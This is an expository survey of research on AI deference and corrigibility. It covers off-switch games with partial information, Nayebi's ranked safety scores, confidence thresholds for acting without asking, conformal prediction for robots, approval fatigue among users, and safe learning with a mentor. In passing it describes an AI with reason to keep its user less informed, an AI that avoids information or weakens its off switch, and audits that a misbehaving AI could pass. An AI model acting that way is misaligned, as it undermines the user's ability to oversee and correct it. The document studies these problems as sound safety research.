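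In the discussion below *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one author agrees that a wrong model of the user is a severe problem and thinks the error can't be removed entirely. They prefer systems that can cope with some error, possibly by staying uncertain between several models of how people behave. This would help in the flying example if one of the models allowed for a user who won't fly. The off-switch theorem offers the least protection when the AI is most confident, which is also when a mistaken model can do the most damage.

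### When each side knows something the other does not

Even a perfectly rational user may lack facts that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) models this case as a game in which the user and the AI each see only part of the situation. The user and the AI still share a payoff, and asking the user a question still doesn't reduce it.

In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI writes code that is compatible with only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. The AI can run the code, drop it or ask the user whether to run it. Dropping the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

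| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

If the AI always asks, its question tells the user nothing about the code, so she has to decide from her version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is

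½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

The best joint policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the AI does ask, the user can infer that the code is modern. She then refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average. The expected payoff is

½ × 1 + ½ × 2.5 = 7/4.

Asking about modern code is still worthwhile, because an AI that never asked could get a payoff of at most ½. The user loses her veto over legacy code, which lowers her payoff by 1 whenever she has version 2.0. But she can now take any question as a warning that the code could crash her computer. Similarly, if a travel assistant asks only about non-refundable bookings, its user learns to check the dates whenever it asks.

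The AI could instead tell the user which code it has written. It could then ask every time, the user would approve only compatible code, and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, there is always an optimal policy under which it defers every time. But if it can pass on only part, as when an assistant has read ten years of email and can't fit it all into a confirmation message, letting it say more sometimes makes it defer less.

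A better-informed user can also lead the AI to defer less. In a second version of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI does best by always asking. She approves only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI does best by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. She then refuses only on version 1.0, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI always asked.

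The extra digit lets the pair run the code in every case except the one where running it loses 5. The user has to know that the code is type B to identify that case, and she can infer this from a question only if the AI doesn't ask about type A.

Garber and colleagues generalize the original off-switch theorem by proving that an AI can always defer without loss if it has no useful information that the user lacks. No simple rule covers the cases between this one and its opposite, in which the AI knows everything the user knows. Giving the user more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less. If the user doesn't consider what the AI's question implies, giving her more information can even lower the payoff, which could give the AI a reason to keep her less informed.

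In both File Deletion games, the user is better off with an AI that sometimes doesn't ask. This is reassuring only if the payoffs reflect everything she cares about, and Garber and colleagues warn that they may not. For example, she might want a say in what runs on her computer even when that makes the result slightly worse. Garber and colleagues show by example that the theorem can fail this way, but they leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

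### An AI that avoids free information

Neth's other objection is that an AI may not value learning. Neth doubts that all AI systems will maximise expected utility and be certain to update by Bayes' rule, as Good's conditions require.

Some decision rules, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, give extra weight to bad outcomes. In a simple version, the agent starts from the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. Squaring makes the improvements count for less, so the agent is cautious.

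Suppose an assistant that follows this rule can book the user's usual hotel, worth 0, or a new one, worth either 10 or −10. It gives the new hotel a 45% chance of being worth 10. It can also ask the user a free question about her tastes. Her answer has a 10% chance of raising this probability to 90% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 40%.

At 90%, the rule values the new hotel at −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2, so the assistant would book it. At 40% or 45% the value is negative, so the assistant would keep to the usual one. If it asks, there is therefore a 1% chance that it ends up with −10, a 90% chance of 0 and a 9% chance of 10. The rule values this prospect at

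−10 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.09² × 10 ≈ −0.12.

This is less than 0, so the assistant books the usual hotel without asking. An assistant that maximised expected utility would ask the question, which it would value at 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The cautious assistant doesn't ask because a favourable but misleading answer might lead it to book a bad hotel.

Designers could avoid such rules. Neth accepts this as a reasonable response but points out that many people are averse to risk and may want an assistant that shares their caution.

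The condition about Bayes' rule is harder to meet. No known method can efficiently carry out exact updating, or even approximate it, in every case. A capable AI might also realise that its updating could go wrong. According to Neth, any chance of this creates some situation in which an agent that maximises expected utility should refuse free information. This shows only that such situations exist, and Neth allows that an AI might defer almost all the time. But Neth sees no good reason to expect failures to defer to be extremely rare, and a single one could do irreversible harm.

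### Ranking deference above the task

Designers can instead write deference into the AI's objective, so that it no longer depends on what the AI expects to learn. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way of turning nearly any goal into one that accepts updates without a loss of performance. It uses predictions of the reward the AI would get if it could prevent updates at no cost. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the AI five separate scores, in order of priority:

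1. Deference: +1 if the AI waits for approval, −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. Access to the off switch: a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the AI tells the user is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Reversibility: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. The task: the user's ordinary utility, which lies between −B and B.

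The AI maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. The weights have to be far enough apart that doing better on the task can never make up for acting without approval, lying or causing a lasting change. For deference, the condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

If the AI waits instead of acting, its deference score rises by 2, which adds 2α₁ to the total. Waiting lowers the total by at most 2α₃ for truthfulness, α₄ for reversibility and 2Bα₅ for the task. The condition makes the gain larger than the largest possible loss. With B = 1 and a reversibility penalty of either 0 or 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet all the conditions. Waiting then adds 14 and subtracts at most 13.

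Nayebi's first theorem covers a single decision. Under these conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth and avoids lasting side effects, and only then pursues the task. The AI waits no matter how error-prone the user is or what each side knows, because it gets the deference score for waiting regardless of the answer. For the same reason, neither of Neth's objections applies to this decision. In the File Deletion Game, Nayebi's AI would always ask. Nayebi also lets the AI send messages, so it could say which code it had written and reach the payoff of 2.

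The proof assumes that the AI can always find a true message that leads to no lasting side effects. An approved purchase of a non-refundable ticket may count as a side effect, depending on which other goals the designers include in the fourth score. If it does, the AI has a reason to choose true statements that discourage the user from buying, because reversibility ranks above the task. The version Nayebi published in February 2026 measures the AI's effects against what would have happened had it done nothing. It also adds penalties for changing the chance that someone presses the switch and for altering the AI's own values.

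This fully deferential AI asks as often after ten years as on its first day, so it can't become an assistant that asks less as it learns. It also relies on the user to refuse bad proposals. Nayebi proves that a perfectly deferential AI can still do harm. For example, if the user loses 2 when the AI acts and 1 when it stops, approving everything leaves her with the larger loss. The result about benefit therefore assumes that she stops the AI whenever going ahead looks worse to her than stopping, and that switching it off is not harmful on average. The first assumption is false for a user who approves requests without reading them.

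The second theorem allows for errors in what the AI has learned. The chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a lasting side effect is at most

C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned total score, and ε_ctrl is how far the AI's policy falls short of the best one. C depends on the safety margins, the amounts by which each gain exceeds the worst loss. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so C = 1 + ⅓ + 1 ≈ 2.33. If ε_model is 0.005 and ε_ctrl is 0.01, the bound is 7%.

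This requires the learned score to be nearly right in every possible situation. The paper's summary uses mean-squared error, but a bound on that average would not be enough for the proof, because an AI with a low average error could still be badly wrong in a rare situation.

The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds, and it is much weaker. Waiting in one round may change everything that happens afterwards, so the safety margins have to exceed

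2Mγ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest total score possible in a round. Nayebi's appendix says that designers can achieve this by adjusting the weights only if γ is below ⅓ at best. The limit is actually below 1/10, because the margin for reversibility is at most α₄ while the ranking makes M more than 4.5α₄. With γ = 1/10, an outcome three rounds away counts for only a thousandth as much as one now. For larger values, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards, but doesn't work through a proof for that case.

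Even where the condition holds, the bound on failure grows exponentially with the number of rounds. It contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = ⅓, this factor is 29,524 for ten rounds and about 1.7 billion for twenty. At γ = 1/10, it is more than a billion for ten rounds. The learned scores would have to be almost perfect for the theorem to give a useful bound for a trip that takes ten decisions to book.

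Two other parts of the theorem also guarantee little. One concerns a meter that runs from 0, when people have full control, to 1, when they have none. If the AI commits none of the failures above, the chance that the meter ever passes λ in T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). For a level of 0.9 and ten rounds, that limit is about 96%. The other part is meant to show that the user benefits overall, but its formula requires the lowest expected task utility in any round to be at least B, which is also the highest possible value. It therefore guarantees a benefit only if every round goes as well as possible and the AI makes no errors.

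Nayebi also proves that no program can determine in every case whether an AI altered by an attacker will ever misbehave. An auditor can instead simulate the AI for a limited number of steps, but the test used in the proof passes any AI whose estimated rate of violations is below 25%. An AI that misbehaved in 10% of runs would normally pass.

The single-decision theorem is the strongest of these results, but using it depends on measuring the five scores accurately. Nayebi proposes ways to measure them with current language models but reports no experiment with the complete design. The proposed measures of truthfulness and reversibility work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). Nayebi leaves it to future work to extend them to agents that use tools for hours at a time.

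## How confident should an AI be before it acts without asking?

An assistant that asks less as it learns needs a rule for when it knows enough to act alone. Suppose it is considering one action, such as buying a particular ticket, and believes with probability p that its user wants it. A right action gains B and a wrong one loses L. A question costs c in time and attention, and for now the user always answers correctly. If she says no, the assistant drops the plan. Its options are worth:

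- acting: pB − (1 − p)L
- asking: pB − c
- doing nothing: 0.

Acting and asking both bring B when the action is right, so B drops out of the comparison between them. Asking avoids an average loss of (1 − p)L and costs c. Acting is therefore better when (1 − p)L is less than c, which means

p > 1 − c/L.

Doing nothing beats asking when pB is less than c, or p < c/B.

If c is 1, the assistant needs 90% confidence to act without asking when a mistake loses 10, and 99.9% when it loses 1,000. For the wedding trip, with B = 10 and L = 50, it should buy the ticket if p is above 98%, ask if p is between 10% and 98%, and do nothing if p is below 10%. If c exceeds BL/(B + L), which is about 8.3 for this ticket, the assistant should never ask. It should then buy the ticket if p is above L/(B + L), or 83%, and otherwise do nothing.

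DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. In their version, the human gives the right decision when asked, so L is the full difference between a right and a wrong action.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this idea to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. When each option's expected utility is plotted against that probability, the result is a straight line, and the thresholds for switching between options are where the lines cross. These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, so LookOut needed more confidence before opening one. A user in a hurry loses more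 when help doesn't appear, so the threshold for acting is lower.

A single threshold may not be enough when the assistant has many options. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the analysis to any number of actions and warns that a fixed threshold on the probability that the user needs help can fail when the actions differ in other ways. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) instead trains a controller to predict each option's chance of success, interaction cost and risk of a critical error. The controller then picks the option with the highest combined utility. Even accurate predictions can rank two options incorrectly when their utilities are close.

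The source of the doubt also matters, as An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision*. An assistant might be 60% sure that its user wants an aisle seat because she chose one on 60 of her last 100 flights, or because 60% of all travellers do. If the figure comes from all travellers, her answer could be useful for years, so it is worth more than the formula implies. If it comes from her own flights, another question would teach the assistant little about her general taste, and it may as well pick a seat she can change.

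### A limit on the probability of harm

The threshold permits a very large loss if it is unlikely enough. Suppose transferring a user's savings by mistake does 1,000 units of harm and asking first does 1. If the assistant is 99.95% sure the user wants the transfer, the expected harm from acting is 0.5, so it moves the money without asking. A designer may prefer a hard limit on the probability of serious harm, such as one in 10,000. That limit would forbid this transfer, which has a five in 10,000 chance of being a mistake.

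A hard limit can give odd results when used alone. A 5% limit on mistakes of any size would allow a 4% chance of losing the user's savings but forbid a 6% chance of wasting a museum ticket. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore combines a hard limit with a test of expected loss. Its agent acts only if the expected loss is low and no greater than the loss from abstaining, and if the probability of a loss above a set size is under a fixed limit.

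In practice the two tests may rule out much the same actions. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) studies robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is safe, the robot should execute it when the probability that it is safe is above 18/19, or about 95%. Adding a hard limit barely changed the average penalty on the calibration data (0.252 instead of 0.251), presumably because the penalty of 20 had already prevented most risky executions. Raising the penalty for unsafe execution to 100 would move the threshold to about 99%, and the robot would ask more often without refusing more often.

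Some actions require permission even when the agent is highly confident. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that an agent pause when required information is missing, when it cannot confirm something the next step depends on, or when it is about to make a binding commitment without explicit approval. These triggers depend on what the action requires, not on the model's stated confidence.

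### Whether the stated confidence is right

The thresholds are useful only if p is accurate. An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 98% of the bookings it calls 98% certain turn out to be right. If only 95% do, buying the wedding ticket at a stated confidence of 98% loses 2.5 on average, while asking would have lost 1. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss, because an overconfident agent acts too often and an underconfident one asks too often.

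They also tested eight language models, since overtaken by stronger ones, on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated itself by 38 percentage points in one set of loan decisions and overestimated itself by 27 in one set of decisions about toxic comments. Applying the threshold was easier than estimating accuracy. After training, one model applied it almost perfectly when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but made the right choice only about 84% of the time without that figure.

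A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for deciding when to ask. An assistant that is right about 90% of bookings and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't show which bookings to ask about. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which also rewards distinguishing likely successes from likely failures. Measuring confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agree has a similar weakness. Derner put each question to a model ten times, and all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model and its settings, so the vote could seldom distinguish fairly high confidence from very high confidence.

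*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that return noisy results, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. A travel assistant that reads three pages about an airline's refund policy may become more confident about the policy without becoming more accurate.

### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction is a statistical method whose guarantee holds even if a model's confidence is badly calibrated. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it to build KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which one they mean. A language model proposes four next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence.

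For a travel assistant with a 90% target, the method would work as follows:

1. The designers collect 99 requests that they have held back from training and label the correct action for each.
2. They score each request as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new request, the assistant keeps every action in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − 0.8, or 20%.
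5. If exactly one action remains, the assistant takes it. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

If the model gives a 62% probability to a hotel near the church and 27% to one near the reception, both remain as options, so the assistant asks. If it gives 93% to the first, only that one remains, so the assistant books it.

The guarantee holds because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct action. In general, with N examples and an allowed error rate ε, designers take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

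The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A worse model leaves larger sets of options, so it asks more often. In a kitchen task with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo reached the right plan 87% of the time with either of two models. It asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options listed last.

Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. For multi-step plans, they scored each example by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. In a sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials but asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

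The 90% guarantee is an average over all requests. If 5% of requests involve irreversible payments, the assistant could get every one of those wrong and still meet it. The assistant may also be right less than 90% of the time when it acts without asking. If it acts alone on 40% of requests, and the 10% it gets wrong are all among them, a quarter of its unassisted actions are wrong. The guarantee also depends on the user picking the right option whenever it appears, and it covers the plan but not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot with PaLM 2 completed only about three-quarters of its tasks, partly because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

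The guarantee also no longer holds when new requests differ in kind from the calibration examples. For example, an assistant calibrated on business trips has no guarantee for a cousin's wedding. Derner makes this criticism and adds that the method ignores how bad a wrong action would be. Yet in Derner's tests, a conformal rule calibrated on household instructions did about as well in two new robot settings as CATWAY, which does take this into account. The conformal rule's average loss was 0.053, compared with 0.052 for CATWAY. An assistant may therefore still decide well without the guarantee, though its designers can no longer prove that it will.

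Later work changes different parts of KnowNo. *CoFineLLM* (2025) builds its sets in much the same way but also fine-tunes the language model to work with them. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples answers repeatedly, so it can be used with models whose probabilities are unavailable. If a model never produces an acceptable answer, no set can contain one, so the guarantee becomes that the system will either include an acceptable answer or abstain. CATWAY replaces the set with calibrated probabilities and adds the option of refusing.

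### Mistakes too rare to count

Conformal prediction needs at least 1/ε − 1 labelled examples to guarantee an error rate of at most ε. With fewer, the prediction set includes every option, so the assistant always asks. Guaranteeing at most one error in a million would take 999,999 examples.

To be 95% sure from direct testing that an assistant's error rate is below r, testers need about 3/r independent trials without an error, when r is small. If the true rate were r, the chance of n trials without an error would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. The table applies this to the threshold for acting when asking a question counts as a loss of 1.

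| Loss from a mistake | Confidence needed to act alone | Error-free trials needed to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 |
| 50 | 98% | 149 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | about 3 million |

A single error raises the last figure to about 4.7 million. Derner's robots executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions, but with so few trials, any one model's true rate could still be as high as 2.1%.

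At ten bookings a day, one user's assistant would need about 820 years to complete three million trials. A company with a million users could collect them within days, but the trials would not be independent, because the same model might misread the same airline's rules for everyone. An update to the model could also make the earlier trials irrelevant.

Reducing L is often easier than proving that errors are extremely rare. If the assistant can hold a fare for a small fee, a mistake loses only the fee, so the assistant needs much less confidence to act. Similarly, when LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened a view of the whole week. Microsoft now includes this principle in its design guidelines, which advise that a system uncertain of its user's goals should clarify them or offer a reduced service.

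### Users who approve without reading

The threshold 1 − c/L assumes that the user's answers are correct. *CAPTURE* (2026) considers answers that are sometimes wrong, in a setting where all mistakes are equally bad. If the agent simply follows the answer, asking is worthwhile only when the agent's own chance of error exceeds c/L plus the answer's error rate.

Asking users frequently can make their answers worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. In a study the company ran, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% caught it. The rate was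 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was comparing people with an automated check that it sells, and the testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Only three of the 16 people surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read such prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

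Suppose the user catches only a fraction s of bad proposals and approves all good ones. Asking then avoids only s(1 − p)L, and the threshold for acting falls to

1 − c/(sL).

For the wedding ticket, the confidence needed to buy without asking drops from 98% to 88% if the user catches 17% of bad proposals. If she catches only 5%, asking is never the best option, and the assistant should buy the ticket above 83% and otherwise do nothing. A wrong purchase would be as harmful as before, but asking no longer gives much protection against it. Each unnecessary question therefore has a further drawback, because it may make her less likely to catch the next bad proposal.

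Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 non-programmers supervise a simulated assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40% of the ones that went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received fewer prompts but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups did not see exactly the same prompts, but it suggests that asking users fewer questions is not enough to protect them from overreach.

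User fatigue can also mislead an assistant that learns from approvals. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under pressure, so their approvals are weak evidence of what they want. The same study suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes adding deliberate friction and flagging low-quality approvals. An and colleagues suggest letting users set a limit on questions.

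### When waiting does harm

The user may also lose something while the assistant waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts the interruption, the work of answering and the delay separately. Suppose the user takes five hours on average to reply and loses 1 per hour because fares are rising. The total loss from asking about the wedding ticket is then 6 instead of 1. The assistant should now buy without asking if it is more than 88% confident, rather than 98%, and drop the idea without asking if it is less than 60% confident, rather than 10%.

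The assistant can reduce this cost by asking early and doing other work in the meantime. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can keep searching for the answer after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds it. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Their method for coordinating the agents reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules in 864 simulated cases. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

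Asking a user to confirm an answer can catch mistakes, but it takes time. In an example from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each exchange makes the result 1% less valuable. If the AI asks for confirmation and the answers disagree, it starts again. Asking for one confirmation raises the expected value from 0.89 to 0.96 of the result's full value, but asking for a second lowers it slightly.

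Sometimes the answer cannot arrive in time. Suppose an airline cancels the user's flight while she is asleep and the last seats on the next one are selling. If doing nothing loses D, acting is better than waiting when

p > (L − D)/(B + L).

With B = 10, L = 50 and D = 30, the assistant should rebook if it is more than 33% sure that the new flight suits her. If doing nothing were harmless, it would need to be 83% sure. The user could settle such cases beforehand, for example by letting the assistant spend up to €300 on rebooking when it can't reach her. But the people in Yan's study who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and that choice would leave the assistant waiting for her to wake up.

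## Can an AI learn its task without making an irreparable mistake?

A confidence threshold helps an assistant that already knows roughly what its actions lead to. An assistant without that knowledge has to learn while it works, and it may make an early mistake that nobody can repair.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose the assistant has to pay the deposit on a flat and finds two websites that look the same, neither of which it has used before. One belongs to the letting agency and the other to thieves, who will empty the account of anyone who logs in. The assistant can find out which is which by logging in to one of them, but if it picks the thieves' site, it will learn this only after the money is gone.

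*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In the formal version, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a state that gives 0, and the agent can never leave either state. An agent that takes the first action with probability p loses, on average, a share 1 − p of the available reward. If the actions' effects were swapped, it would lose a share p. At least one of these shares is half or more, so no learning method can do well in both cases, however long it runs.

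Many learning algorithms nevertheless come with a proof that their average regret per step falls to zero. Most of them try every possible behaviour and keep what works. An assistant could find its user's favourite restaurant this way. If nine of the first ten restaurants disappoint her, nine bad dinners out of perhaps a thousand barely change the average. But the proof holds only if those nine dinners don't make the other 991 any worse.

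Theorists assume away irreparable mistakes by resetting the agent to its starting point after each attempt, requiring that it can get from any state to any other, or stipulating that its actions don't affect what it faces next. A less obvious way is to compare the agent, at each step, only with what someone else could achieve from its current position. By that standard, an assistant that has lost the user's savings is still doing well if it then does as well as anyone could with no money left.

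Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that destroys long-term value, and points out that algorithms of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) says that to learn the best policy in every possible environment, an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including irreversible ones. The paper proposes a pessimistic agent instead.

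An agent that faces traps therefore needs some knowledge it did not get by trial and error. Kosoy argues that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. It may be easier to let the agent ask people than to write the knowledge down for it.

### A mentor who can be asked

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the AI sees an input at each step, such as a travel request with its dates and prices, and either acts or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do and the AI does that. An action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the payoffs. If the mentor is a travel agent whose payoff is 0.99999 at each of 1,000 steps, and the AI's is 0.99997, their chances are about 99%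 and 97%.

The agent never sees the payoffs, so everything it learns about danger comes from the mentor's choices. After a booking, it might find out that nothing went wrong, but not whether the risk had been one in a million or one in ten.

The main theorems measure regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two chances, which is about 0.02 in this example. This is stricter than subtracting one chance from the other. Over a long enough period, even a careful mentor may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, and the plain difference would then be close to zero however badly the agent behaved.

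Plaut and colleagues want both the agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks to approach zero as the planned number of steps, T, grows. Total regret does not shrink during a run, because the agent cannot undo risks it has already taken. Designers therefore choose the agent's settings for a particular T, and when T is larger, they make the agent take less risk per step from the start.

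The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to cases the mentor has not seen. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Suppose the mentor would take one action for input x and another for input x′. Using the second action for x instead of the first changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. Their example is a 3 mm spot on an X-ray. If a doctor says it is safe to ignore, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

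### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Local generalization alone does not solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks its mentor for help falls to zero, its regret is unbounded in the worst case. The agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe then falls towards zero, even if the mentor never causes one.

The proof uses an environment in which inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent has two actions. The interval is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The danger is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at the edges, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

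The proof needs many more sections than questions, so that the agent has to guess in most sections, but far fewer sections than T, so that wrong guesses are dangerous enough to matter. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps and L is 1. The proof would use about 31,600 sections. The agent guesses wrong about 500,000 times, with an average risk of about eight in a million each time. Its chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake is about e^(−3.95), or 2%. With 10,000 questions in 100 million steps, that chance is about four in a million.

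No single guess in this example is very dangerous, but the agent fails because it makes so many and never learns enough to stop guessing. But the example requires a very odd mentor, whose choices follow no pattern across tens of thousands of narrow bands. Such a mentor would be like a user who wants to fly with one airline when the fare is between €100.00 and €100.05, another when it is between €100.05 and €100.10, and so on at random.

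### Following a learned policy and asking in unfamiliar cases

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class might contain all policies of the form "ask before paying more than some limit". Some of these policies ask about a €100 payment and some don't, but any policy that asks about one payment also asks about every larger one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the construction above, the VC dimension grows without limit as T grows.

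If the class has a finite VC dimension, the proof also requires the inputs to be spread out enough that an adversary can't aim them at the exact points where the agent is still unsure. The inputs can be arbitrary if the class meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension.

For a travel assistant that decides whether to book or decline each offer, the algorithm would work roughly as follows:

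1. The assistant keeps a list of candidate policies for the mentor and gives each one a weight.
2. At each step it asks the mentor with a fixed probability, whatever the offer, and lowers the weight of the policies that got the answer wrong.
3. On the other steps it draws a policy at random according to the weights. Suppose the policy recommends booking.
4. It looks for the most similar earlier offer that the mentor chose to book. If even that one is too different, it asks, and remembers the answer.
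5. Otherwise it books.

On the first day, the assistant has no earlier answers to draw on, so every offer is unfamiliar and it asks the user about each one. Asking also lets it choose correctly in Heaven or Hell, if the mentor knows the right action. Here the user is the mentor, and can tell the assistant which website belongs to the letting agency.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, because policies that disagree with the mentor lose weight. The similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If the assistant wrongly books an offer at distance δ from one that the mentor booked, local generalization limits the extra risk to Lδ. Multiplying these two limits gives the limit on total regret.

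Suppose the algorithm runs for a million steps and each input is described by one number. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks at random on one step in ten, and also when an input is unfamiliar, meaning more than 0.0001 from every relevant earlier input. It asks about 100,000 random questions and another 10,000 about unfamiliar inputs. It makes about 100 mistakes, so its regret is about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

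Both assumptions are necessary. The construction with many sections shows that the result fails when the class of policies is too rich, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it also fails for a simple class without local generalization.

### How the number of questions grows

If n numbers describe each input, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the limit on regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves a second pair of rates, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and T^(−1/(2n+2)), for a version of the same method. The table gives both pairs for a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

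| Numbers describing each input | Questions, 2025 version | Regret limit, 2025 version | Questions, 2026 version | Regret limit, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 0.29 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

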